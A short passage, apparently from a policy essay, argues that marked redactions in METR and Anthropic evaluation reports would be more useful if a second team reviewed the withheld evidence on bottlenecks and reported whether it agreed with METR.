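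Marked redactions would be the easiest remedy to introduce, since METR and Anthropic already use them. But readers learn only that something was removed, so redactions work best when someone else can examine the removed material. If a second team had read the redacted evidence on bottlenecks and reported whether it agreed with METR, the public would have had an independent check on METR's judgement, and Anthropic could still have kept the details from its competitors.
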